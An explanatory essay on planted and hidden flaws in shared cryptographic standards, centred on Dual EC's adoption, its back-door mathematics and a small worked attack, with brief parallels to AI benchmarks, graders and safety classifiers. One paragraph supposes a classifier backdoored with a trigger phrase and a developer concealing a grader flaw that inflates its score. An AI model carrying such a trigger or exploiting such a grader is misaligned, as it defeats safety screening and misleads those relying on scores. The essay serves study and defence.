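# Concealed weaknesses in standard cryptographic and AI evaluation components: adoption, public review, certification and recall

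## Standard components and the weaknesses that can hide in them

In cryptography, a component is a part that somebody specifies once and many others reuse, such as a cipher, a random-number generator or a table of fixed numbers. Browsers, banks, phones and government networks share a fairly small set of these components because a few standards bodies approve them and most developers use what those bodies approve. This saves much duplicated work, but a flaw in one component affects everyone who built it in.

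Some approved components have contained a concealed weakness, a flaw that defeats the component's purpose and that nobody has disclosed to the people relying on it. The best-known example is Dual EC, a random-number generator that the US government standardised in 2006. Anyone who holds a certain secret number can predict its output. AI developers now share components too. They test models on common sets of questions, score the answers with common software and screen conversations with filters that other people trained. In both fields, people have to find such flaws and then get the affected components out of use.

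### Why developers build in parts they have not judged

*Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) describes the choices facing a programmer who needs random numbers. Many published methods are free to use, but public evaluations have found some of them unsafe. Programmers who privately invent their own methods usually do worse, and outsiders tend to break these methods as soon as they see them. A careful programmer could read the whole research literature and choose a method that has survived scrutiny, but hardly anyone has the time. Most instead use a standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) or the International Organization for Standardization (ISO).

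Five roles make up this chain. The designer invents the component. The standards body chooses it and publishes a specification. The implementer turns the specification into software or hardware, often as part of a library such as OpenSSL, which thousands of other programs use for encryption. A testing laboratory checks that the implementation does what the specification requires. The relying party uses the component, trusting everyone else's approval.

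In North America, laboratories have a formal role in a programme that NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security run jointly to examine cryptographic modules, the self-contained pieces of software or hardware that do a product's encryption. Independent accredited laboratories test each module against a standard called FIPS 140, and the programme reviews their reports. NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016), a web page last reviewed in November 2026, gives the total as more than 5,000 modules since the programme began, of which over 1,000 are active. US federal agencies must use encryption that has passed through the programme, and NIST regards any other encryption as equivalent to leaving the data in plain text.

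The relying party is usually far removed from the code. Hurst (2026), in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*, describes a customer who has bought a product that contains OpenSSL. The manufacturer may have built the library into the program file, in which case updating OpenSSL on the same computer doesn't change the product, and the customer can only ask for a new build. The manufacturer may also be waiting for certification. OpenSSL released a version with new algorithms, meant to resist quantum computers, in April 2025, and the certificate for the corresponding module followed about 19 months later. A customer who won't wait has to take on the module, the laboratory work and the upkeep alone.

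### Ciphers, generators and constants

A cipher uses a key, which is a string of bits, to turn a readable message into an unreadable one, and someone with the right key can turn it back. Every extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try but adds almost no work for the user. Short keys can be broken quickly. Schneier, Fredrikson and colleagues (2015), in *Surreptitiously Weakening Cryptographic Systems*, report that by 1996 researchers with ordinary hardware could break the 40-bit keys then found in exported browsers within 30 hours. Long keys make this kind of search impractical, so an attacker with money and patience might prefer to weaken the component itself.

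The rule for what may be secret in such a system dates from 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who taught German in Paris, published six requirements for military ciphers. The second was that the system must not depend on secrecy and must cause no trouble if the enemy steals it. The mathematician Claude Shannon later put it as "the enemy knows the system". In the modern form that Petitcolas (2023) gives in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*, security must lie only in the choice of key, and the designer should treat everything else as public knowledge. Any secret may leak, so a system should have few secrets, and they should be easy to replace. A user can change a key in a moment, but nobody can quickly change an algorithm in millions of devices.

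Kerckhoffs asked designers only to assume that the enemy knows the method, which does not require publishing it. But a design that meets his requirement is no less secure once published, and outsiders can then look for mistakes. A back door is a planted weakness that only the holder of some secret can use. It breaks Kerckhoffs's principle by making the users' security depend on a second secret, which they did not choose, cannot change and do not know about.

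Keys have to come from somewhere, and this is the job of a pseudorandom generator. The computer first gathers a little true randomness from unpredictable physical events. The generator then stretches this small amount into as many numbers as the software asks for. It holds an internal state, s, which it updates at each step by a fixed rule f, and it computes each output r from the state by a second fixed rule g:

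s₁ = f(s₀), r₁ = g(s₁); s₂ = f(s₁), r₂ = g(s₂); and so on.

Nothing in this process is random after the start, so anyone who learns the state at any step can compute every later output. The rule g must therefore be one that nobody can run backwards.

The danger comes from how software uses the generator's outputs. When a browser opens a secure connection, the server sends some of its random numbers unencrypted, as one-time labels for the session, and uses others from the same generator to make the secret key. An eavesdropper who can work out the generator's internal state from one of the public numbers can repeat the server's calculation and get the same key without attacking the cipher, so even a flawless cipher doesn't prevent this.

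A generator can also fail because it starts with too little randomness. Between 2006 and 2008, the version of OpenSSL in Debian, a widely used free operating system, started with only 15 bits. According to Schneier and colleagues, affected machines could produce only 32,767 different key pairs of a given kind, few enough for an attacker to compute them all in advance.

The rules f and g often contain constants, which are fixed numbers given in the specification and shared by every implementation. Ciphers have constants too, such as the fixed substitution tables, called S-boxes, in the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the United States adopted in 1977. Constants are a good place to hide a weakness because they look arbitrary to most readers, and usually the software would have run equally well with any of a vast range of values. An implementer can do little about a doubtful constant,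 since a product with different S-boxes could not read messages encrypted with standard DES.

### The parts of an AI evaluation

AI developers measure their models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A program usually called a harness presents each task to the model, supplies whatever tools the rules allow, enforces limits on time or length and collects the answer. A grader then decides whether the answer counts as correct or safe. For a sum, the grader may only need to compare two numbers. For a programming task it is normally a suite of tests that the model's code must pass, and for an essay or a conversation it is often a second AI model following written instructions. The published score is typically the share of tasks that the grader passed.

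A safety classifier is a model that labels text as allowed or disallowed. A developer can use one to screen the requests sent to another model or the replies it produces. Evaluators also use these classifiers as graders, to count how often a model produces something harmful. If the same classifier does both, any harmful reply it wrongly allows would also be missing from the count.

The five roles apply unevenly to AI evaluation. A research group that publishes a benchmark is its designer. A company that runs the benchmark on a new model is an implementer, because it must choose or write a harness. A customer or regulator who reads the score is a relying party. Often nobody acts as the standards body or the accredited laboratory, and a benchmark becomes standard because people keep citing it.

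Kerckhoffs's principle is hard to apply to AI benchmarks. A cipher's designer can publish the whole design because only the key, which each user picks, has to stay secret. A benchmark has no such small, replaceable secret. If its creators publish the tasks and answers, these can end up in the data used to train later models, which is known as contamination, and a high score may then reflect memorization. If they keep the tasks private, outsiders cannot check them for mistakes. The whole test is then the secret, and replacing it means writing a new test.

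### Planted, withheld and unknown weaknesses

A weakness can be serious without being concealed. IBM first conceived DES with 64-bit keys, the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service, wanted 48, and they settled on 56. Many people suspected that the NSA could break keys of that length, but anyone could read the key length in the standard. Lotus Notes, an office program of the 1990s, is a less clear case. Its export version encrypted 24 bits of every 64-bit key so that the NSA could recover them, which left the agency only 40 bits to search. The technical documentation described this, but Schneier and colleagues observe that customers may never have realised it.

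Weaknesses that really are concealed can usefully be grouped by who knows about them. Someone may have planted the flaw. Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, sold weak algorithms for years. According to Crypto Museum, when doubts arose, the company usually replied that the algorithm was an old one and that an improved version would soon be out. One common method of weakening a machine was to shorten the effective length of the key, so that the machine accepted a long key but used only part of it.

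In other cases somebody finds a weakness, or a way of finding weaknesses, and keeps it secret. Differential cryptanalysis is an attack that feeds a cipher pairs of messages with a chosen difference and works out the key from the differences in the outputs. Biham and Shamir developed it publicly in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*. Shortly before their book went to the publisher, Don Coppersmith of IBM revealed that the DES design team had known of the attack in 1974 and had built in safeguards against it. *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, by Coppersmith, shows that these safeguards force an attacker to obtain more than 10¹⁵ bytes of chosen text. But while the method stayed private, other designers could produce ciphers without such safeguards, and the few people who knew the method could have seen the flaw when users could not.

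The Debian fault belongs to the remaining kind, the weakness that nobody knows about. A developer disabled two lines of code because a debugging tool had flagged them as probable errors, but those lines supplied most of the generator's randomness. Nobody noticed for about two years, even though the source code was public.

These categories describe what people know about a flaw, so a flaw can move from one to another without changing. If whoever first noticed the Debian fault had kept it secret, the accident would have become a withheld weakness for as long as they did so. Dual EC has been through several stages. Two cryptographers at the firm Certicom had worked out the attack by January 2005 and, Bernstein and colleagues write, apparently did not report it to the ANSI group in which they took part. Two Microsoft researchers announced it publicly in August 2007. Anyone able to change the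 constants can take over such a back door, and in 2012 unknown parties replaced the relevant constant inside network equipment made by Juniper. 1Password, a maker of password software, concludes that an unidentified party held a working key to that equipment's traffic for three years.

It is generally much easier to prove that a flaw exists than to prove what its author intended. Schneier and colleagues call the person who introduces a weakness the "saboteur", but they say the word describes a role and implies no intent. They apply it to the Debian developer, whose mistake they take to be honest. A malicious developer could have made the same edit with the same excuse. The mathematics of Dual EC proves that whoever chose the constants could have kept a key, but not that anyone did. Researchers had to substitute their own constants, for which they knew the key, to demonstrate the attack on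 real software. NIST declined to withdraw the generator in 2007, saying it had "no evidence that anyone has, or will ever have" the secret numbers.

That was a poor reason for keeping it. Bernstein and colleagues reply that an honest designer would have thrown the key away, but that a random-number generator should not have a key in the first place. The evidence about intent came six years later, when newspapers reported on leaked documents in September 2013. Anyone who waited for that evidence would have kept using the component until then. Intent does matter for other decisions. A planted flaw suggests that someone may already be exploiting it, and it is a reason to examine closely whatever else the same designer supplied.

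All of this applies to AI components with little change. Somebody could train a safety classifier to pass any request that contains a certain rare phrase, known as a trigger. A company might notice that a popular grader accepts empty answers and say nothing because the error raises its own model's score. The tests in a coding benchmark may reject correct programs for years without anyone noticing. In each case, an outsider who found the fault could demonstrate it with an input that sets it off, but would have trouble showing who had known about it.

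### Validation, certification, withdrawal and recall

People often confuse the terms for what institutions do with a component. Validation is a laboratory's check that an implementation conforms to its specification. Certification is an authorised body's formal statement that the component meets stated requirements. NIST, however, uses "validation" for the whole process, including the certificate. By contrast, it uses "compliant" to mean only that the vendor believes its product meets the standard.

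Neither step establishes that the design is sound. If the specification contains a bad constant, a faithful implementation contains it too, and the laboratory is right to pass it. The certificate also covers only the module itself. NIST states that there is no assurance that a product built around a validated module uses it correctly.

Withdrawal is when an approving body ends its approval, wholly or in part. When NIST marks a certificate "revoked", nobody may cite it as proof of compliance any longer. A "historical" certificate is more than five years old or was retired by NIST during a rule change, and its holder has not necessarily done anything wrong. NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* set 21 September 2026 as the date when all certificates under the older FIPS 140-2 standard would become historical. *FIPS 140-2 Sunset* (Ivezic, 2026) explains what the change means for buyers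 and for systems already running. The replacements were not ready in July, when FedRAMP (2026), the US government's programme for approving cloud services, counted 285 modules under review and another 234 still in laboratory testing. FedRAMP told providers that they could keep using a historical module if they recorded it as a risk.

Recall means finding the component wherever it is running and replacing it. A standards body can withdraw a component with a notice on a web page, but it generally has no list of the machines that contain it, and the people who could replace it may be several contracts away from the people at risk. The Heartbleed bug illustrates how far replacement can lag behind a repair. This fault in OpenSSL, made public in April 2014, let an attacker read pieces of a server's memory, including its secret keys. Changing one line of code repaired it, but Schneier and colleagues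 cite a survey from four months later in which 97% of the servers scanned had still not been properly fixed.

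## How a standards body adopts a component

A standards body can take a finished design from a single supplier, have a committee write one, put a text to a vote of national delegations, or hold an open competition. These routes differ in who designs the component, who can object, who must answer objections, and how much of the exchange is recorded. Dual EC passed through ANSI, ISO and NIST between 2003 and 2006. Its adoption is unusually well documented because journalists and lawyers later obtained many of the internal papers.

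### Four routes to a standard

DES came from a single supplier, IBM. The US government published the complete specification for public comment, and several academics objected, but IBM and the NSA did not disclose the reasons behind the design of the S-boxes.

ANSI relies on committees such as X9, which writes standards for the financial industry. X9's members, mainly companies and public agencies, draft the text together and can object at any stage. Outsiders normally have to buy the document and may not know that the committee is working on it.

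ISO's members are national standards institutes, each with one vote. A country can attach comments to its vote, and the draft's editors have to address them. This gives many governments a formal say, but the drafts circulate mostly among delegates, and ISO sells the finished standards.

In an open competition, the standards body publishes its requirements, accepts designs from anyone and invites everybody to attack them. NIST replaced DES this way. It announced the plan in 1997, accepted 15 candidates in 1998, cut them to five in 1999 and in 2000 chose Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, as the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). Entrants had to publish their designs and explain their choices. Their rivals had the skill and the motive to find mistakes, and NIST gave its reasons for the final choice in a public report.

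NIST opened a similar competition in 2016 for algorithms that resist quantum computers. It accepted 69 entries the next year, and in August 2024 it published the standard for ML-KEM, a method for two computers to agree on a secret key. Even a competition that lasts years can't prove that the winner is sound. SIKE, one of the entries, had been under public review for more than four years when two researchers broke it on an ordinary computer in 2022.

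### Dual EC at ISO, ANSI and NIST

By the summer of 2003, an ISO subcommittee was well into drafting a standard for random-number generators that did not include Dual EC. Of the 24 countries that voted on the draft, 19 approved it. They sent in more than 150 comments, mostly small corrections. Only the United States objected to the whole document. Its delegation wrote that the draft lacked depth and that ISO should work from an ANSI draft called X9.82 instead, though it conceded that X9.82 was unfinished. The delegation attached a 153-page replacement that fully described Dual EC, including its constants. Two years later, ISO published a standard that included Dual EC.

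Bernstein and colleagues, who reconstructed this history, call it a "rather blunt takeover". The voting rules did not prevent it, and other delegations might have gone along because they were being offered a longer and more detailed text without giving anything up. The stated objection was about thoroughness, so it gave nobody a reason to examine one particular generator closely.

ANSI and NIST were working on almost the same text in parallel. In July 2004 NIST held a workshop on it. ANSI gave NIST special permission to post the draft beforehand, and NIST took it down afterwards. Several NSA employees took part, but Don Johnson of the security company Entrust presented Dual EC. The generator ran thousands of times slower than its alternatives, which Johnson justified by saying it offered "increased assurance".

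None of the workshop papers named a designer. NIST's eventual standard, Special Publication 800-90, listed Elaine Barker and John Kelsey, both of NIST, as its authors. Kelsey said publicly in December 2013 and again in 2014 that the design had come from the NSA. He had not been able to judge it himself. In a working draft of the section on choosing a generator, he wrote "here's the limit of my competence" and asked for help from someone with the right mathematics, suggesting "one of the NSA guys". The NSA was thus a main source of advice on the quality of a design it had supplied.

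Dual EC uses two constants, P and Q, which are points on a curve. Anyone who knows the secret number linking them can predict Dual EC's output. On 27 October 2004 Kelsey emailed Johnson to ask where Q came from. Johnson replied 25 minutes later that Q was in essence "the public key for some random private key". That private key is the secret number. Johnson added that Q could also be generated in a standard way that would leave nobody with such a key, but that the NSA had "kyboshed this idea" and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. Kelsey forwarded the exchange to a colleague at NIST. He wrote in 2014 that he hadn't understood at the time why it mattered.

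NIST published its own draft on 16 December 2005 and asked for comments by 1 February 2006. This gave the public six and a half weeks, including the Christmas holidays, to assess four generators. The review also came late, since the ISO standard is dated 2005. After the deadline, NIST acted on comments that Matt Campagna of Pitney Bowes sent on 3 February and that Johnson sent on 31 March, and it kept editing into May. In June it published the standard with Dual EC unaltered, although academics had by then warned that the output was biased. The collection of public comments that NIST put online in 2014 left out these late exchanges, which are known only because the journalist Jeff Larson obtained them.

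NIST's version was free to read, but ANSI and ISO charged for theirs. Bernstein and colleagues think the prices were high enough to interfere with public evaluation. Kelsey said in 2014 that ANSI's public review was "not very public". Someone who bought a copy would have found the value of Q, but no explanation of where it came from and no named contact at the NSA.

### The NSA's explanation and the 2013 documents

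According to Kelsey, Niels Ferguson of Microsoft raised the possible back door in the ANSI group in 2005. The NSA replied that it had generated P and Q "in a secure, classified way", that it wanted existing devices with those values to be able to pass NIST's validation, and that other users could reasonably generate their own. Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, has similarly said that the agency wanted the generator for its own use.

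This explanation is plausible but incomplete. An agency that had already built Q into its equipment would have wanted a standard that allowed it, but that doesn't explain why Johnson had to keep quiet about a safer way to choose the constant. Reuters also reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid the company RSA $10 million in a deal that made Dual EC the default generator in BSAFE, a library RSA sold to other software makers. An agency that only wanted a generator for its own devices had no obvious need to pay for this. The two motives are compatible, since the NSA could have used Dual EC internally and kept the key to everyone else's generators.

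The leaked documents that the *New York Times* printed with its first article in September 2013 speak in general terms, for example of an aim to "influence policies, standards and specification for commercial public key technologies", although the leak is often taken to settle the matter. The article reported that classified memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness, written the standard and pushed it on the international group, privately calling the effort "a challenge in finesse". *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG* (Kostyuk and Landau, 2022) notes that the article made clear which generator it meant but did not name it, and that the name followed several days later.

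The documents are good evidence that the NSA had a programme for weakening commercial cryptography through standards, but they do not contain the secret number or show that anyone used it to read a message. The case that the agency planted this particular back door also depends on the journalists' account of the memos, Johnson's email, the payment to RSA and the mathematics. Together, these make an innocent explanation hard to believe.

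### What NIST's reviewers found

NIST began a review of its procedures in November 2013, and in February 2014 it asked its Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, a standing group of outside advisers, to arrange an independent review. The committee recruited seven experts, including the cryptographers Ron Rivest and Bart Preneel, the computer scientist Edward Felten, and Vint Cerf of Google. Federal law on advisory committees barred them from issuing a joint report, so each wrote a separate one. The committee's *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014) draws on all seven reports.

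The committee concluded that "several shortcomings and procedural weaknesses" had led NIST to include Dual EC. It told NIST to document its decisions carefully and openly, hire more cryptographers and use competitions where appropriate. It said NIST may ask for the NSA's advice but must be able to assess it, using its own staff or outside cryptographers, and reject it when necessary. The committee also recommended that NIST's managers re-examine the requirement to deal with the NSA and ask for changes wherever it interfered with independent work.

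The reviewers' brief excluded the processes of the NSA and other standards organisations, so they could not make findings on how Dual EC had got through ANSI and ISO. One of the seven reviewers was ANSI's chief operating officer. NIST told the reviewers that it had done a technical review but no formal internal investigation. The committee believed that NIST had reconstructed events in good faith and as thoroughly as possible "given the records and time available". That is a considerable qualification, because poor records were part of the problem.

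The reviewers also learned that NIST had never written down how it develops cryptographic standards before drafting NISTIR 7977. NIST adopted the final version in 2016. The document commits NIST to principles that include transparency, openness, balance and technical merit. It describes the steps from identifying a need to reviewing a standard already in force, and lists open competitions among the methods for developing standards. It also covers NIST's relationship with the NSA. NIST wrote these rules for itself, and an outsider who thinks it has broken them has few remedies besides complaining in public.

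Objecting publicly to a draft standard is easier than it was in 2006. NIST takes comments on its drafts through an open mailing list, where other readers can see them at once. In November 2024, Bernstein (2024), in *NISTIR 8647, Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, told NIST that its draft plan for retiring older algorithms was ambiguous. He predicted that some readers would think the plan banned the older algorithms even in combination with a new one, and that others would think it allowed such combinations.

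### Why NIST kept its position, and where the NSA lost

Other countries kept using NIST's standards after 2013. Some governments and companies wanted alternatives, but Kostyuk and Landau found that nearly a decade later no credible one had emerged. NIST had removed Dual EC within seven months of the 2013 news reports. It also had expertise that neither the European Union nor any private body could match, and it had cooperated with academic cryptographers for about fifteen years. Kostyuk and Landau contrast this cooperation with the much longer conflict between those academics and the US government as a whole.

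Their explanation for the continued use of NIST's standards is partly trust and partly the lack of an alternative. Researchers who trust NIST because they watched it run the AES competition would still have that reason to follow it if a competitor appeared, but a company that follows NIST because its customers demand certificates would not. We therefore can't tell from the standards' continued use how far people believe that the 2014 reforms worked.

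In 2013, NSA researchers published Simon and Speck, two cipher families for very small devices such as sensors, and the United States proposed them to ISO. Everyone knew who had designed the ciphers, but delegates from several countries, including Germany, Japan and Israel, were still suspicious. They complained that the designers had explained too little about their choices and their own security analysis. The NSA withdrew the weakest versions in 2017. In 2018 the ISO subcommittee dropped both ciphers from the standard under discussion, although a separate ISO group for radio tags published specifications for them later that year.

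Nobody had found a back door in Simon or Speck, and outside analysts had broken only cut-down versions. The delegates rejected the ciphers because of who had made them and the answers the delegates had received to their questions. ISO may have turned down two good ciphers. But plenty of others were available, and a standards body in that position can reasonably ask a supplier with a bad record to explain more than other suppliers. In 2003 the delegates had accepted a text containing an unexplained constant from the same country.

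### The IETF and ML-KEM without a second algorithm

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the protocols that computers use to communicate. It has no formal membership and does not decide by voting. Anyone can join a working group's public mailing list, and the chairs judge when the group has reached "rough consensus". An objector can appeal to an area director, then to the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG) and then to the Internet Architecture Board.

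Since 2025 this system has been under strain from a dispute about TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic. Everyone involved wants TLS to resist quantum computers, but they disagree about how. A hybrid runs ML-KEM alongside an older method based on elliptic curves and combines the two results into one key, so an attacker has to break both. Pure ML-KEM, also called solo ML-KEM, drops the older method. The IESG approved the hybrid as a proposed standard, and the argument over it was mainly about which combinations to recommend. The pure version has been far more contentious.

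In April 2025, the working group's chairs asked whether to adopt a draft on pure ML-KEM, and two weeks later they announced that the group had agreed. One of the three chairs stood aside because she was an author of the draft. In *Complaint regarding a declaration of consensus to adopt a non-hybrid draft*, Bernstein (2025) argued that the other two had erred in both procedure and conclusion. He is the first author of the Dual EC history, and his co-author Tanja Lange has also opposed the draft. In a later appeal, Bernstein objected that the responsible area director had declined to "get to the content of the complaint". An IETF evaluation of the messages, requested by the IESG, then supported the chairs' decision.

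Adopting a draft only means that a group will work on it. The chairs asked in November 2025 whether to publish this one, and reported in the IETF's *WG Last Call* thread that "we do not have consensus to publish the document as is". They asked again in February 2026, which prompted the *Complaint regarding recent TLS chair actions* (2026), and a third time in June. On 19 July one of the chairs, Joseph Salowey, declared rough consensus. *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that the chairs put support at "roughly 7/10" among established participants and people with demonstrated expertise. The IESG (2026) then invited final comments from the whole IETF by 13 August. Melnikov reviewed the draft for the IETF's security directorate in *draft-ietf-tls-mlkem-09 ietf last call Secdir review* and rated it "Ready".

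Supporters say that publishing a method is different from recommending it. The draft is for an "informational" document, and the IETF's registry will mark pure ML-KEM with an N, meaning that the IETF has not said whether it is suitable. Dukhovni (2026), in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, describes the aim as a stable specification for people who have already chosen the pure version. Some products already use it, and the bodies responsible for mobile networks and wi-fi have asked for a text to cite. The NSA's rules for US national security systems require ML-KEM at its highest setting. A pure version is also simpler, because the software runs only one method. Daniel Apon, who was NIST's lattice cryptographer while it standardised ML-KEM, wrote to the group in favour of going ahead.

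Supporters add that ML-KEM is strong enough to stand alone. Its security depends on problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), and it uses lattices with extra structure to keep the keys small. Bernstein's cr.yp.to blog post *Understanding lattice risks* (2026) quotes a participant who points out that no known attack uses this structure to outperform general methods at ML-KEM's actual sizes. The participant also cites a proof that links average cases of the problem to the hardest ones, but grants that it holds only asymptotically, as the sizes grow without limit. Bernstein replies that there are "many differences between marketing and reality".

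Opponents object to giving up the hybrid's protection against a flaw in ML-KEM when it adds so little overhead, though they do not claim that anyone has broken ML-KEM. Lee (2026), in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, says the hybrid adds 32 bytes and less than a millisecond of computing. A public key for the usual size of ML-KEM is already 1,184 bytes long. An eavesdropper can record traffic now and decrypt it whenever somebody finds a flaw, so a break in ten years would expose every recorded session that had used ML-KEM alone. Lange also doubts that the N in the registry will help, since many readers take any published IETF document as an endorsement.

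Dual EC came up in this dispute too. In ML-KEM, one computer picks a random value and the other recovers it, so the second computer sees output from the first one's random number generator. Jacob Appelbaum raised this on the list, and a warning citing research on exploiting Dual EC in TLS was added to the draft.

The opponents have the better technical argument for ordinary users, and the supporters hardly contest it, since most of them accept that the hybrid should be the recommended choice. The two sides disagree mainly about the effect of publication. Ivezic, a consultant, considers the decision to publish defensible but criticises how the chairs reached it. A European Commission official asked the chairs for the numbers and the method of weighting. Salowey replied that the emails were public and that the chairs did "not intend to release any further detailed analysis". The IETF's record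 is therefore almost complete, but it lacks an account of how the chairs got from several hundred emails to a decision.

Later events have strengthened the case for the hybrid. On 30 November 2026 the AI company Anthropic released four papers on lattices, based on work by its Claude models. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* describes the main result as a quantum algorithm that solves some of the structured problems behind ML-KEM faster than earlier methods, but only at sizes far beyond those in use. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that a panel of 21 independent cryptographers found that the attack falls far short of breaking the standard. The participant's claim about actual sizes therefore still holds, but the asymptotic results he took comfort from now look less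 reassuring. The panel advised organisations to keep adopting ML-KEM, use its highest practical setting and combine it with a scheme built on different mathematics.

Mozilla's *Accelerating our post-quantum transition* responds to an NSA notice about undisclosed discoveries that affect some encryption now in use. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, assumes that a well-funded government may be able to break at least one widely used older system. If that system were the older half of the hybrid, users would have only ML-KEM's protection, as they would with the pure version. Mozilla still prefers the hybrid, and the NSA also favors it to some extent in its public advice. iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration* reports that an NSA advisory points to the hybrid methods, by then published as RFC 10024, even though the agency's own suite specifies only ML-KEM.

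### Questions to ask about an adoption

Someone deciding whether to rely on a newly approved component can put these questions to the body that approved it:

- Who designed the component, and who employed them? The names on the cover may be those of the editors.
- What does it do better than the components already approved? A slow or awkward design needs a specific justification, and "increased assurance" is not one unless somebody can produce the proof.
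- Where did each constant come from, and is the person who knows free to say?
- Could outsiders read the full draft without paying, and did they have enough time before the important decisions? A comment period at the last of three organisations may come too late to change anything.
- Who at the standards body understood the design well enough to reject it without the supplier's help?
- Who had to answer each objection, and can anyone read both the objection and the answer? This should include objections that arrived late, if the body accepted other late comments.
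- Who made the final decision, and could another person follow their reasoning from the published record?
- If the component fails, does anything else protect the people using it?

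## Checking where the constants came from

A reader of the Dual EC specification could check that the point Q was on the right curve, but any other point the NSA might have picked would have passed the same check. The danger is in the relation between Q and P, and the arithmetic behind it is short enough to follow by hand on a small curve.

### How one output gives away the next state

An elliptic curve modulo a prime p is the set of pairs (x, y) of whole numbers below p for which y² and x³ + ax + b leave the same remainder on division by p, plus one extra point that acts as zero. A fixed rule adds any two of these points to give a third. For a point P, sP means the sum of s copies of P. A computer can work out sP quickly even when s is 256 bits long, but on a well-chosen curve nobody knows a practical way to recover s from P and sP. Recovering s is called the discrete logarithm problem,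 and much of today's encryption depends on its difficulty.

Dual EC keeps one secret number, its state s. If x(R) means the x-coordinate of a point R, the whole generator is:

s(i+1) = x(s(i)P), r(i) = x(s(i)Q).

The first formula gives the next state and the second gives the output. Now suppose that somebody knows a number d for which P = dQ. They see the output r(i), which is the x-coordinate of s(i)Q. The curve's equation gives them the matching y, up to a sign that has no effect on the x-coordinates that follow, so they have the point R = s(i)Q. They multiply it by d:

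dR = d·s(i)Q = s(i)·dQ = s(i)P.

The x-coordinate of s(i)P is the next state, so an attacker who computes this point can run the generator from there without learning s(i).

The private key in Johnson's email could serve as a back door. A designer can take P from an existing standard, pick a secret number e and publish Q = eP. *The basic back door*, a 2014 web page by researchers who studied Dual EC, explains that d is then the inverse of e modulo the number of points on the curve. That number is prime for each of the Dual EC curves, so the inverse exists and is easy to compute.

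### A worked example with 19 points

The curve y² = x³ + 2x + 2 modulo 17 has 19 points, counting 18 pairs (x, y) and the zero point. The sum of (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) is (x₃, y₃), where x₃ = λ² − x₁ − x₂ and y₃ = λ(x₁ − x₃) − y₁. The slope λ is (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁), or (3x₁² + 2)/(2y₁) if the two points are the same. The arithmetic is modulo 17, where dividing by a number means multiplying by its inverse.

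Let Q = (5, 1). Its first nine multiples are:

| k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| kQ | (5,1) | (6,3) | (10,6) | (3,1) | (9,16) | (16,13) | (0,6) | (13,7) | (7,6) |

The other nine mirror these, since kQ and (19 − k)Q have the same x-coordinate. The designer secretly chooses d = 3 and publishes P = 3Q = (10, 6).

A user's generator is in state 7 and outputs x(7Q) = 0. Its next state is x(7P) = x(21Q) = x(2Q) = 6, which gives the output x(6Q) = 16. The state after that is x(6P) = x(18Q) = 5, which gives the output x(5Q) = 9.

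The designer sees only the first output, 0. Putting x = 0 into the equation gives y² = 2, and 6 is a solution because 36 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 17. The designer then triples the point (0, 6). Doubling it uses the slope 2/12, which is 3 modulo 17, and gives (9, 1). Adding (0, 6) again uses the slope −5/9, which is 7, and gives (6, 3). The x-coordinate is 6, so the user's state is now 6, and the designer can predict the outputs 16 and 9 before they appear. The other square root, 11, would have led to (6, 14) and the same state.

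With 19 points, anyone could find d by trying every value. The curve in the real standard has about 2²⁵⁶ points, and the best known general methods would need around 2¹²⁸ steps to find d. The designer avoids this work by choosing d first.

### What the attack costs on real software

On P-256, the curve Dual EC normally uses, an x-coordinate has 256 bits. The generator discards the top 16 and releases the other 240 (30 bytes). An attacker who holds d has to guess the missing bits, which takes at most 65,536 attempts. About half of the guesses fail immediately because no point on the curve has that x-coordinate. For each of the rest, the attacker computes the state that would follow and compares its output with the next numbers the generator releases. On average, the attacker makes about 2¹⁵ guesses, of which about 2¹⁴ need the full test. Each further discarded bit would have doubled the work,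 so releasing far fewer bits would have made the back door unusable.

Richard George, the former technical director at the NSA, said in May 2014 that he had challenged critics to generate their own parameters and recover data "in real life", and that nobody had done it. Bernstein and colleagues had posted such an experiment the month before, in a paper with seven other researchers and Stephen Checkoway as first author.

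The group replaced P and Q in several software libraries with points for which they knew d, set each library up as a TLS server, and measured how long it took to recover a connection's secret key.

When a TLS connection opens, the server sends 28 random bytes and usually a 32-byte session number, all unencrypted. The amount of computation the attack required depended on the order in which each library generated these numbers and on how much of a 30-byte block it sent intact.

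| Library and situation | What the attacker must guess | Longest time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| RSA's BSAFE-C | 16 bits | 0.04 |
| RSA's BSAFE-Java | 32 bits | 64 |
| Microsoft's SChannel, with an earlier connection to the same server | 32 bits | 63 |
| Microsoft's SChannel, one connection only | about 34 bits | 183 |
| OpenSSL (repaired), extra input known | 16 bits | 0.02 |
| OpenSSL (repaired), exact time unknown | 16 bits and the microsecond on the clock | 83 |

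BSAFE-C drew the session number and the 28 public bytes consecutively and saved leftover bytes for the next request, so it exposed a complete block. BSAFE-Java exposed only 28 bytes of a block, which left another 16 bits to guess. SChannel altered four bytes of the session number before sending it and drew the secret key before the 28 public bytes, so an attacker with a single recording had to start from the altered session number. OpenSSL had a fault that stopped Dual EC from running at all, and the researchers had to fix it before testing.

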